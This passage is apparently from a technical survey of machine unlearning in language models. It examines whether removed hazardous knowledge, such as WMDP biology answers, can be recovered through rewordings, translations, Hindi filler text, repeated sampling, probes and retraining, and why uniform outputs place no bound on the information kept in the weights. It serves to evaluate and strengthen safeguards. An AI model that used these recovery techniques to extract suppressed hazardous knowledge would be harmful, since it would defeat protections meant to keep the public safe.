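Rewording a question within English also brings answers back. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on all 15 rewordings of a question, each asked both alone and after unrelated questions with their answers. On 100 questions about lesser-known historical events, this test raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43 percentage points compared with asking a single question. It also raised the original model's accuracy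 by 31 points. Much of the increase therefore comes from giving a model with patchy recall more attempts.

Some methods do pass such tests. Singh and colleagues' method got none of the 100 questions right under any rewording, though it had been trained on other rewordings. By the rule above, zero correct answers out of 100 puts an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, points out that an empty answer to the original wording doesn't show that a fact is gone. Its method also scored near zero on the reworded questions that come with TOFU.

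The study most relevant to hazardous knowledge is by Jang and colleagues, who tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. They rewrote the questions as conversations and poems, translated them into about ten languages, removed or replaced technical terms, and added irrelevant text before the questions.

The method that failed was ELM (erasure of language memory). On Zephyr-7B it scored about 30% on the original questions and between 28% and 33% on all the translations and rephrasings. Irrelevant text in English or Latin raised the score to about 40%, and irrelevant text in Hindi raised it to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the model before unlearning. ELM versions of three other models scored between 47% and 59% with the same Hindi text. Translations and rephrasings alone would have exposed only one of the four models, a Llama 3 version whose score rose from 34% to 44% when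 the questions were rewritten as conversations.

RMU stayed between 27% and 33% on Zephyr-7B under every rewording, and TAR (tampering attack resistance) did about as well on a Llama 3 model. TAR's result may partly reflect general damage to the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, reports that the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. The rewordings were also fixed in advance, and nobody in this study searched for the wording that would work best against RMU or TAR. Before the result for ELM, there was little reason to expect that Hindi filler would matter so much more than a Hindi translation.

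### Repeated sampling

Most benchmarks look at one answer per question, which the software produces by taking the most probable token at every step. This is called greedy decoding. Deployed models usually sample instead, and users can ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how much difference this makes. They drew 200 answers to each question and scored how far each one gave away the true answer. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, and c out of n answers leak, the estimate is

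1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that a random batch of k contains no leak. If 2 out of 200 answers leak, Leak@1 is 1%, but Leak@128 is 87%.

They report the following values on TOFU, for a small Llama model that had to forget 10% of the authors, with unrestricted sampling.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
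| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE, their own method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The rise comes mostly from the first revealing token. If that token has a probability of 2%, for example, greedy decoding never picks it, but repeated sampling eventually does, and the model then often completes the answer with high confidence. Leakage therefore depends heavily on the decoding settings. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, up to a set total probability. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set this total to 20%, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with k. A company can enforce such a setting on a model it hosts, but anyone who has the weights can change it.

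The retrained reference also climbs from 0.169 to 0.622, though it never saw the answers. In another of their examples, the question is which new number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. An NPO model gave an irrelevant answer under greedy decoding but produced the correct "669" within 64 samples, and so did a reference model that had never read the article. The score therefore counts lucky guesses as leaks. On a four-option question, a model that knows nothing and guesses evenly would include the right letter in 16 samples 99% of the time, and the user would still not know which letter it was. The gap between an unlearned model and the reference is the relevant evidence of residual knowledge. At k = 128, it is 0.12 for NPO and negative for BLUR-NPO. A high score still matters if the user can check each candidate, as with a password.

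Sampling can also give a limited guarantee. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, count the leaks among n samples for one query and compute an upper bound on the probability that the next sample leaks. With no leaks, the 95% bound is again about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 samples. This bound applies only to that query and those decoding settings, and a user who drew another 1,000 samples could still get a few leaks.

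Their remedy is to *lower* the entropy on forget-set questions, so that the model keeps giving the same harmless answer and sampling rarely draws another. Entropy maximisation tries to prevent the same leak by raising the entropy. Both can work in principle if the output distribution doesn't depend on the right answer, which is possible at any entropy. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added the entropy-lowering term to NPO, it didn't help, as Leak@128 was 0.764 with the term and 0.745 without it.

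### Models trained for high entropy

Most of these results concern methods that don't aim for uniform outputs. Singh and colleagues train their model to answer "No idea", which is a low-entropy target. Skow and colleagues tested gradient difference, RMU and a variant of NPO, and the methods in the Leak@k study are similar. ELM, which failed with the Hindi filler, doesn't train for uniformity either. These studies are a reason to test entropy-trained models more widely, but they aren't evidence that those models leak.

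TAR is a partial exception. Its training simulates an attacker who trains the model further on hazardous text, and maximises the entropy that remains afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues found that its entropy on held-out biology text stayed close to the maximum for about the first 200 steps of such an attack. TAR's stability under Jang and colleagues' rewordings is therefore the best evidence that high-entropy training can generalise beyond the tested wording, though Jang and colleagues didn't measure entropy on the reworded questions. The first released version of TAR had a weakness to certain inputs. Tamirisa and colleagues traced it to hazardous material included in the retain set by mistake, and no longer saw it after they cleaned the data and retrained.

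As a baseline, the same team trained a Llama 3 model simply to maximise entropy on the tokens of the forget set. Its WMDP scores, before anyone tried to recover anything, were:

| Subject | No unlearning | Entropy maximisation | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 33.2% | 31.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 50.0% | 27.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.7% | 29.5% |

On chemistry, entropy maximisation had no detectable effect on accuracy, since a difference of 2.2 points is within the noise for about 400 questions. The biology score is also well above chance. Either the flat outputs on chemistry text didn't carry over to multiple-choice questions on the same subject, or they did and the correct letter still had the highest probability. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, uniform outputs on tested material don't imply uninformative outputs everywhere.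 It may be possible to tune the baseline better, and RMU shows that the chemistry score can be lowered.

Patil and colleagues' entropy-trained models point the same way, since rewording the question often recovered the deleted fact.

Repeated sampling may be a particular problem for methods that flatten only part of the distribution. Zhai and colleagues' method, for example, levels only the top candidates for the first tokens of a sensitive phrase. If there are ten candidates, including the true token, and together they hold nearly all the probability, sampling will draw the true token about one time in ten. The model may then complete the phrase. With an even distribution over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the true first token would come up on average once in 128,000 draws.

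## What it means for weights to hold information

### The counterfactual definition

Under Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning has removed a fact such as the World Health Organization's founding year if the resulting weights would not be predictably different had the year been 1949 instead of 1948.

In symbols, Y is the answer to the question, θ is the weights after ordinary training, and U is the unlearning procedure. U fully removes the answer if and only if the mutual information is zero:

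I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two years goes into the training data, then trains and unlearns a model, and repeats the process many times. This produces two sets of weight vectors, one for each year. The mutual information between the year and the weights is zero when both sets come from the same distribution, so that nobody given one of the vectors can guess the coin toss better than half the time. If some method guesses correctly with probability *a*, the weights carry at least 1 − h(a) bits, where h(a) is the entropy of an event with probability *a*. For example, if a method is right 90% of the time, the weights still hold at least 0.53 of the one bit. Failing to beat 50% is only weak evidence that the information is gone, because a different method might do better.

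The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the data. If the retain set mentions the organisation's fiftieth anniversary in 1998, the founding year can be worked out from it, so even a model retrained without the forget set would hold the bit. WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, doesn't meet this condition as published, because some of its questions test skills and others overlap in the information they test. Deeb and Roger therefore filtered it before using it.

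If the retain set contains no information about the year, the retrained reference satisfies the definition automatically. So does a procedure that sets every weight to zero. The definition specifies only what information must be removed, not what the model should do instead.

### A bound on every reader

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) asked an earlier version of this question about image classifiers in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. In one of their examples, after an attempt to remove a handwritten-digit network's knowledge of the digit 9, the network gives every picture of a 9 a random label from 0 to 8. They point out that the network may still contain information about the 9 and merely suppress it in the output.

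Golatkar, Achille and colleagues use the term *readout function* for anything computed from the weights. Asking the model a question and recording its answer is a readout function, and so is training a probe on its activations. Their later paper, *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020), gives the entropy of the output on the forget set as a popular example. A developer who measures output entropy has therefore checked one of a very large number of readout functions.

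To cover all of them at once, the 2019 paper compares two distributions of weights. One comes from training on everything and then unlearning. The other comes from training on the retain set alone, possibly followed by some processing that doesn't depend on the forget set. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between these distributions limits what any readout function can achieve:

information about the forget set in any readout ≤ average KL divergence between the two distributions of weights

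By the data-processing inequality, computing on the weights cannot create information about the forget set that the weights lack, so no readout can contain more of that information than the weights do. Finding little of it with one readout function does not limit how much another could find.

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) means that, if an unlearned model and one that never saw the data were equally likely, someone trying to distinguish them would be right at most 55% of the time. At 1 nat, the limit rises to about 85%. In an illustration of their method, Golatkar and colleagues report less than 1 nat of remaining information about the forgotten data. That is a tight limit if the data held thousands of bits, but it doesn't rule out that the model kept the full answer to a question like the World Health Organization's founding year, where the whole answer is a single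 bit.

The divergence is also hard to compute for a deep network, because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that training produces. Methods that guarantee a small value usually add noise to the weights, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### Fisher information

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, tried to measure all the information in a network's weights. They start by observing that many weights can change with little effect on the loss, so these could be stored at low precision or dropped. A weight has to be stored precisely, which takes more bits, if changing it slightly ruins the predictions.

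Their definition uses two distributions over the weights: P, chosen before seeing the training data, and Q, chosen afterwards. Q spreads the weights out as far as the loss tolerates, and the information in the weights is the KL divergence of Q from P. More exactly, Q minimises

expected training loss + β · KL(Q ‖ P)

where β sets how much extra loss is acceptable for each unit of information saved. P and Q are choices of code, much like a choice of units. They make no claim about how training actually distributes the weights.

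For a single weight whose P is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation 1, and whose Q is centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the divergence in nats is

ln(1/σ) + σ²/2 − 1/2

The weight holds 5.9 bits if it can shift by only about 0.01 without raising the loss much, and 0.5 bits if it can shift by about 0.5.

When P is the average distribution of weights over all the datasets that might have been drawn, the expected divergence equals the mutual information between the weights and the data. When P and Q are Gaussian and the network predicts most of its training data correctly, the divergence depends mainly on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the weights change slightly.

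Computing mutual information requires knowing which other datasets were possible, whereas Fisher information can be computed from one trained network. But Fisher information measures how much the model's current predictions depend on a weight, not what the weight stores. If a network still contains a fact but its last layers block it, small changes to the weights that store the fact barely affect the output, so those weights have almost no Fisher information. The measure also describes the weights with as much noise added as the loss tolerates, while a downloaded file contains their exact values. It can also be a poor estimate of mutual information. In a toy model with one parameter, Achille and colleagues found that the Fisher-based upper bound was too high by orders of magnitude.

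### One file and no coin toss

A developer who releases a model releases one set of weights, trained on one dataset in a world where the World Health Organization began in 1948. Because the year, Y, is fixed rather than random, its entropy is zero, and so is its mutual information with anything, whatever the weights contain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, in Shannon's theory, objects that aren't random contain no information. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, it therefore makes sense to say that a *procedure* removes the year, but not that a particular set of weights lacks it.

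Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the same weights can count as both trained and not trained on the data to be forgotten. Each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost the same average. For standard models and datasets, they replaced batches containing the data with batches that didn't contain it, and reached the same weights up to a small error. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that a developer can offer an auditor only evidence of having run a particular algorithm.

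Whose data went into a model matters a great deal for privacy, but less for preventing weapons misuse. Dangerous weights would be exactly as dangerous if somebody could have reached them using only harmless data. A developer worried about misuse cares what people can get out of those particular weights, wherever it came from.

One way to ask that is to consider many facts in one model instead of many possible histories of one fact. The weights are fixed, but the answer depends on which question is randomly chosen. If the facts are independent, anyone who uses the weights to beat chance on questions whose answers they haven't seen must have got information about those answers from the weights. Deeb and Roger estimate the quantity this way, by retraining the unlearned model on some of the facts and testing it on the rest. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026)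 uses internal representations instead of weights, and defines residual knowledge as the information about a target that the original and unlearned models' representations share.

### Description length

Another way around the problem is to define information using compression instead of probability, which makes sense for a single file. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines the information a model contains about some data as the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, minus the length of the shortest program that outputs it with the model available.

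For example, the answers to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions are a list of letters from A to D. If the four letters are equally common, writing down the list takes 2 bits per question, or 2,546 bits. If a 300-bit program can produce the same list from the weights, the weights hold about 2,246 bits of information about the list. We subtract the program's length because a long enough program could contain the answers itself.

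No general algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from the model's probabilities. An answer with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. At a probability of 97%, the answer takes 0.04 bits, so they credit the model with 1.96 of the 2 bits. At 25%, it takes the full 2 bits, and they give the model no credit.

A model with flat outputs would therefore score zero. But the estimate uses the weights in only one way, while the definition allows any. A shorter program might rephrase the question, read a middle layer, or train the model a little first. The estimate is only a lower bound, so a score of zero doesn't show that the weights hold no information.

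Morris and colleagues also subtract whatever a reference model can predict without having memorised the data, so that a sum the model can work out isn't counted as memorised. That is sensible in a study of memorisation, but for hazardous knowledge it could hide part of the problem, because a model that can deduce a dangerous step is as useful to an attacker as one that memorised it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply compression to fine-tuning. They encode each training answer using the model's prediction just before it trains on that answer, and add up the bits used. They then subtract the bits needed to encode the same number of new answers with the final model. The remainder is the *excess description length*, the amount of useful structure that training has written into the weights. It can help distinguish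 drawing out an ability the model already has, which may take few bits, from teaching it a new one.

Suppose an unlearned model assigns equal probability to every option, so its loss is 2 bits per question. Someone trains it on 20 of the 1,273 answers, and its loss on the unseen ones drops to 0.2 bits each. The excess description length is 20 × (2 − 0.2) = 36 bits, while the total reduction in loss on the other 1,253 answers is about 2,255 bits. If the facts are independent, the 20 training answers can't have supplied the others, so the weights must have held them already, even though the model's answers before training were no more informative than guesses. Donoway and colleagues make the general point that a test comparing only behaviour may not distinguish a latent ability from an absent one.

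### Usable information

Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Someone who intercepts a message encrypted with a public key has, by that measure, everything in the original, because with enough computation they could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue for a measure that depends on the reader. They choose a family V of prediction methods and define the information that X gives about Y as

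I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average number of bits that any method in V needs to encode Y after seeing X, and H_V(Y) is the smallest average number without seeing X. If V contains every possible method, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only methods that a person could run, I_V from an encrypted message to its plaintext may be almost zero.

With X as the weights and Y as the answers, the family V represents the methods a reader can use to get Y from X. A model with exactly flat outputs has zero usable information for people who can only ask the standard questions, but it may have a lot for people who can also train probes or fine-tune it. Usable information fits the practical concern better than mutual information does, and researchers can estimate it from a limited sample, with known error bounds, if the family is simple enough. Deeb and Roger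 grant that safety doesn't strictly require complete removal, since making information hard enough to reach might be enough. They still recommend aiming for removal because researchers tend to overestimate how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards.

The disadvantage of usable information is that it doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can increase it. Decrypting a message, for example, creates usable information where there was almost none. A limit on what some family of methods can read from the weights therefore doesn't cover someone who transforms the weights before applying one of those methods. Golatkar and colleagues' KL bound does cover that person. A certificate based on usable information has to include such transformations among the things a reader can do.

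Finzi and colleagues describe an extreme case, the pseudorandom generator, whose output looks random to anyone with realistic computing power but without the secret seed. A model could in principle store hazardous text in a similarly scrambled form. All the information would still be there by Shannon's measure, but nobody could feasibly read it without the key. Whether a developer should accept that would depend on how safe the key was. The unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested were far weaker, since moderate retraining recovered most of the answers the models had learned in pretraining.

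### A bit budget

The 2,546 bits of WMDP answers come to about 320 bytes, or a few lines of text. Judging how small that is relative to all the information in a model requires an estimate of how much a model can store.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate exactly, and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, and the WMDP answers would take up about one part in 6 million. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences and found about 3.6 bits per parameter, which makes the share one in 11 million. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

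Real models probably store less than 2 bits per parameter. That figure requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times during training, and with 100 exposures it falls to 1 bit. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven times as much junk text, capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by another factor of 20. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would hold only 400 million bits of useful knowledge, but the WMDP answers would still take up less than one part in 150,000 of that capacity.

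Models don't usually answer every question correctly. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the best score on the biology questions is 86.4%, from the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. If its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, its top choices carry about 1.2 bits of information about the correct answer per question, or 1,540 bits in all.

Any measure that adds up or averages over the whole network can't detect quantities this small. An estimate accurate to 0.1% of the total information in the weights could still be off by 16 million bits, more than 6,000 times the size of the answer list.

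The distance that unlearning moves the weights is no better a measure of removal. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, moves many weights a long way without changing anything the network computes or stores. Conversely, someone could write the whole answer list into the last bit of each of 2,546 weights. In a common 16-bit format, this would change each of those weights by less than 1% and the full weight vector by a few millionths of its length.

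Experiments on real unlearning methods give mixed evidence that larger weight changes make forgotten material harder to recover. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method changes the weights much more than NPO does and also resists relearning better. But *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 unlearned models and found that total distance only weakly predicted how much forgotten material came back after further training, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (−1 would be perfect). The correlation was −0.78 for a score of whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, by 1.51 and 1.49. After further training that included forget-set data, the extraction score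 rose by 0.20 for the NPO model and by 0.70 for the RMU model. Which weights change seems to matter more than how far they move, but this score, like distance, predicts recovery and doesn't measure how many bits of information remain.

The answer letters are a poor measure of hazardous knowledge, and some of them overstate it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that three models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question text, apparently from patterns in the options. Excluding those questions leaves 868 answers, or 1,736 bits.

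In general, though, a model has to know much more to answer a question freely than to pick the right letter. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a date of birth is one of 67,200 possibilities, so it carries about 16 bits of information, while a four-option question about it tests at most 2. A person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject and employer together carry about 47 bits, while five four-option questions test at most 10. The text that a developer wants a model to forget contains even more information. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. At that rate, a million words of research papers would contain up to 700,000 bits, which is hundreds of times as much as the letters but only about 0.004% of 16 billion bits.

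Skill is harder to count. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score on WMDP may lack the reasoning ability to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. That ability is mostly general, and developers want to keep it. Skill also doesn't fit the counterfactual definition, which needs an answer that could have been different. The World Health Organization could have been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, but there is no obvious alternative value for knowing how to troubleshoot an experiment. Deeb and Roger accept that their evaluation doesn't extend to capabilities such as coding, because a capability is hard to split into facts that reveal nothing about one another.

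## Why uniform outputs put no limit on the information in the weights

### The data processing inequality

Suppose again that a coin toss decides whether the training data gives 1948 or 1949 as the World Health Organization's founding year, and that someone puts one fixed question about it to the finished model. The toss Y affects the released weights θ. The weights turn the question into activations R just before the final layer, the final layer turns those into probabilities p, and the software draws a token Z:

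Y → θ → (R, final layer) → p → Z

The final layer appears beside the activations because it is also part of the weights and could hold the fact by itself. Each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. Under that condition, the data processing inequality applies at every step, so information about Y can only stay the same or shrink:

H(Y) ≥ I(Y; θ) ≥ I(Y; R, final layer) ≥ I(Y; p) ≥ I(Y; Z)

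The proof splits one quantity in two ways. Someone who has the weights learns nothing more about the year from a sampled token, so I(Y; θ, Z) = I(Y; θ). Counting the token first gives I(Y; θ, Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; θ | Z). Therefore

I(Y; θ) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; θ | Z)

The last term is the information in the weights that the output doesn't reveal. It is never negative, which proves the inequality. If the output is exactly uniform whichever year was in the data, I(Y; Z) is zero, and the weights can hold anything from zero to the full bit. Asking more questions doesn't change this, because Z can stand for the answers to every possible question.

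So the information in the outputs is a lower bound on the information in the weights. If a model's outputs reveal the year, its weights still contain it. But a model that passes every output test may have lost the year or kept all of it. To get an upper bound on the information in the weights, a developer would also have to show that I(Y; θ | Z) is small, and simple examples show that it can be as large as the information in the whole fact.

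### A parameter that shrinks but keeps its sign

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, describe a model with a single parameter θ, which is also its output. It starts at zero. The harmful fact is a label Y that is either +1 or −1, and the model trains on it once. All other training examples are safe and have the label 0. With squared-error loss, each training step moves θ a fraction η of the way towards the current label, so after the harmful example and k later safe ones,

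θ = η(1 − η)ᵏ · Y

With a step size of 0.1 and 100 later steps, this is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ · Y, or ±0.0000027. The model's loss on the harmful example is 0.499997, compared with 0.5 for a model that never saw it. The sign of θ still gives the label exactly, so the parameter holds the full bit.

Like nearly uniform answers to multiple-choice questions, this output hides the label only from users who get sampled answers. If θ is the log-odds of one option over another, such a user would need about 1.5 trillion samples to be 95% sure of the label, but someone with the weights can read it from the sign of θ.

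Rosati and colleagues point out that the exactness depends on having no noise, and that rounding or noise would change how much information survives. With the finished parameter rounded to 16-bit half precision, whose smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, the sign would survive about 140 later steps and then disappear. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 after 100 steps would leave the sign correct only 50.1% of the time.

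The size of a trace therefore matters only relative to the noise around it. Randomness in real training could drown out a trace in any one weight, but a fact can leave traces in many weights at once. If a million weights each had a trace of this size with independent noise of 0.001, someone who knew which way each trace should point could add them up and be right 99.6% of the time.

### A final layer that ignores a direction

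Activations can also hold a fact that the exact output probabilities don't reveal. For example, a model might have two activations, r₁ and r₂, and two possible answers, 1948 and 1949. Its final layer computes the logits r₁ and −r₁ and doesn't use r₂. For the question about the founding year, r₁ is 0, and r₂ is +1 if the year in the training data was 1948 and −1 if it was 1949. Both logits are zero, so each answer gets exactly 50%, the maximum entropy, even though r₂ encodes the year. The same layout works for any number of forbidden questions, with r₂ encoding the right answer to each while r₁ still determines the answers to permitted ones.

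The final layer can give r₂ a nonzero weight and still leave the output unchanged, as long as r₂ raises every logit equally, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) states the general rule that if the final layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, a change δ in the activations changes the logits by exactly Wδ. Benchmarks, red-teaming and every other test based on outputs can therefore detect δ only through Wδ.

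*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that about a dozen directions in GPT-2's final activation space have almost no effect on the logits, and that certain neurons write almost exclusively to them. The shape of the final layer doesn't require this. A language model's final layer has many more outputs than inputs (50,257 logits from 768 activations in GPT-2), so every direction could in principle affect the logits.

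Those neurons can still change the output indirectly. The model rescales its activations to a standard size before the final layer, so a large component in a direction that layer ignores shrinks everything else. If that component is ten times as long as the rest, the rest shrinks by a factor of √(1 + 10²), or about 10, which has much the same effect on the output as a temperature of 10. A model could therefore flatten its output by adding a large component in an ignored direction, without removing anything it had computed about the answer.

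There is evidence that trained models use directions like these. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of directions to which the final layer responds least and shuffled their contents between positions in the text, in four of the later layers. When given passages that contradicted well-known facts, Qwen3-8B rated the passage's answer as more likely than the well-known one in 88% of cases before the shuffle and 22% after it. For a Llama 3.1 model, the share fell less, from 83% to 65%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions about cities that it had to answer from memory fell only from 100% to 99%.

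The weakly read directions helped these models use the passage, but recall of stored facts hardly depended on them. The experiment doesn't show that unlearning moves facts into those directions. Later layers could still bring the directions' contents into the output, since the shuffle had an effect.

A change to the activations can have a weak effect on the logits overall and still alter the predictions. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final activations of ten language models along the 5% of directions that the final layer amplifies least. The logits moved less than under random changes of the same length, but the predictions changed several times as much on average, because these directions carry much of the difference between the few most plausible tokens. A direction can hide a fact completely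 only if moving along it leaves the gap between every pair of logits unchanged.

Exact uniformity is also a limiting case. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that, in a standard language model, two different prompts almost surely give different output distributions, so at most one of the two can be exactly uniform. An argument about real models therefore has to work for outputs that are nearly uniform and directions that the final layer nearly ignores.

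### A theorem about nearly ignored directions

The group that proposed the Leak@k measure has tried to supply such an argument. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, call a direction v ε-insensitive if moving the activations one unit along it changes each logit by at most ε, apart from a shift common to all of them. Let C be the prompt together with any part of the answer already written, and let Y now be the right answer to a prompt drawn at random from a dataset. Their Theorem 1 gives two bounds, in nats:

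I(Y; R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(Y; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

Here μ is the average position of the activations along v for a given answer, and Var(μ) is its variance across answers. N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, a measure of spread that equals the variance if μ is Gaussian. τ² is the variance of the noise along v. The final layer affects only the second bound, through ε. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that the final layer can reduce the leakage at the output to zero while the activations keep an arbitrarily large amount of information.

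The conclusion doesn't follow, because the bound on the activations averages over prompts, while the bound on the output holds the prompt fixed. The weights are also fixed in this setup, so the prompt determines the activations, and the output adds only the randomness of sampling. Once the prompt is known, the output therefore gives no further information about the right answer, and I(Y; Z | C) is exactly zero for every model, including one that answers all the questions correctly. If each question has one right answer, knowing the question leaves no uncertainty, in Shannon's sense, for the output to reduce.

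The bound on the activations has the opposite problem. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights and ordinary gradient descent, and the paper reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. The activations therefore identify the prompt. If each question has one right answer, they also carry all the information about that answer, even in an untrained network, though a reader would still need to know the answers to use that information.

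| Quantity measured | Activations | Sampled output |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the answer, averaged over prompts | All of H(Y), for almost any network | Depends on what the model knows |
| Information about the answer, given the prompt | Zero | Zero |

The theorem compares the top left cell with the bottom right one. Neither depends on whether the model has unlearned anything.

Its assumption about noise also contradicts the rest of the setup. The theorem requires Gaussian noise along v that is independent of both prompt and answer. But the activations are a fixed function of the prompt, so the prompt and answer together determine this noise. Noise that is both determined by them and independent of them must be constant, so τ² is zero and no model can satisfy all the conditions at once.

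Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) dealt with a related difficulty in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. In the deterministic networks they considered, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is either infinite or a constant that doesn't depend on the weights, so they added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron. Adding noise wouldn't fix Theorem 1, because I(Y; Z | C) would still be zero. The theorem's lower bound is also uninformative for a fact with a finite list of possible answers. Entropy power is zero for any variable that takes finitely many values, so the bound shows only that the activations hold at least zero bits.

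A version of the result holds if the randomness comes from training instead of from the choice of prompt. Each of many runs uses the same question and the same final layer, sets the founding year by coin toss, and then trains and unlearns a model. The activations vary with the year and also by chance from run to run, so it is reasonable to assume that the noise doesn't depend on the year. Both quantities also refer to the same question.

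Suppose 1948 puts the activations at +1 along v and 1949 puts them at −1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and ε is 0.01. The argument behind Reisizadeh and colleagues' upper bound then limits the output's information about the year to 0.0001 nats, or 0.00014 bits. Reading the sign of the activations along v gives the correct year 97.7% of the time, so the activations hold at least 0.84 bits. The example works only if nothing else in the activations depends on the year, because the year could otherwise reach the output through directions that the final layer uses.

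The two-activation model doesn't rely on a theorem or on noise. If the coin toss decides the sign of r₂, arithmetic is enough to show that the model's activations hold one bit about the year and its output holds none. The experiments in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* train new decoders on hidden activations, and they don't depend on the theorem either.

### Retraining only the last layer

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, produced a similar gap by training a real network. They tried to make a ResNet-18 image classifier, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, forget one class. They froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer to imitate the original model's outputs with the forgotten class removed by setting its logit to minus infinity. This method, which they call *head distillation*, took 6.2 seconds. The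 five published unlearning methods they compared it with took 30 to 60 times as long.

Head distillation did about as well as any of the six methods on the usual output tests. The resulting network never classified an image of the forgotten class correctly, and it kept its accuracy on the other classes. One test measures whether a classifier can tell from the outputs that the forgotten images were in the training data, and here head distillation came closest of the six to a network retrained without the class. Its output distributions were the second closest to those of the retrained network.

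All the earlier layers were identical to the original's. The last layer of a ResNet-18 with ten classes has about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights, so more than 99.9% of the weights were unchanged, and so were the activations that reach the last layer. A developer who looked only at these scores would have ranked this network among the best-unlearned ones, even though its activations still contained everything they had before. For this reason, Jeon and colleagues propose the Information Difference Index, a measure based on intermediate activations.

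The target in this experiment wasn't a uniform distribution, so the result applies to uniform outputs by analogy, but the analogy is close. The last layer receives 512 activations, so each class's average activations are a point in a 512-dimensional space. If the points for the ten classes are linearly independent, some last layer gives ten equal logits at the forgotten class's average and leaves the logits at the other nine averages unchanged. Outputs for individual images would be only roughly uniform, because their activations scatter around the class average. The more tightly the class clusters, the closer to uniform its outputs would be. Jeon and colleagues didn't try constructing such a layer.

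### Whether ordinary training finds such solutions

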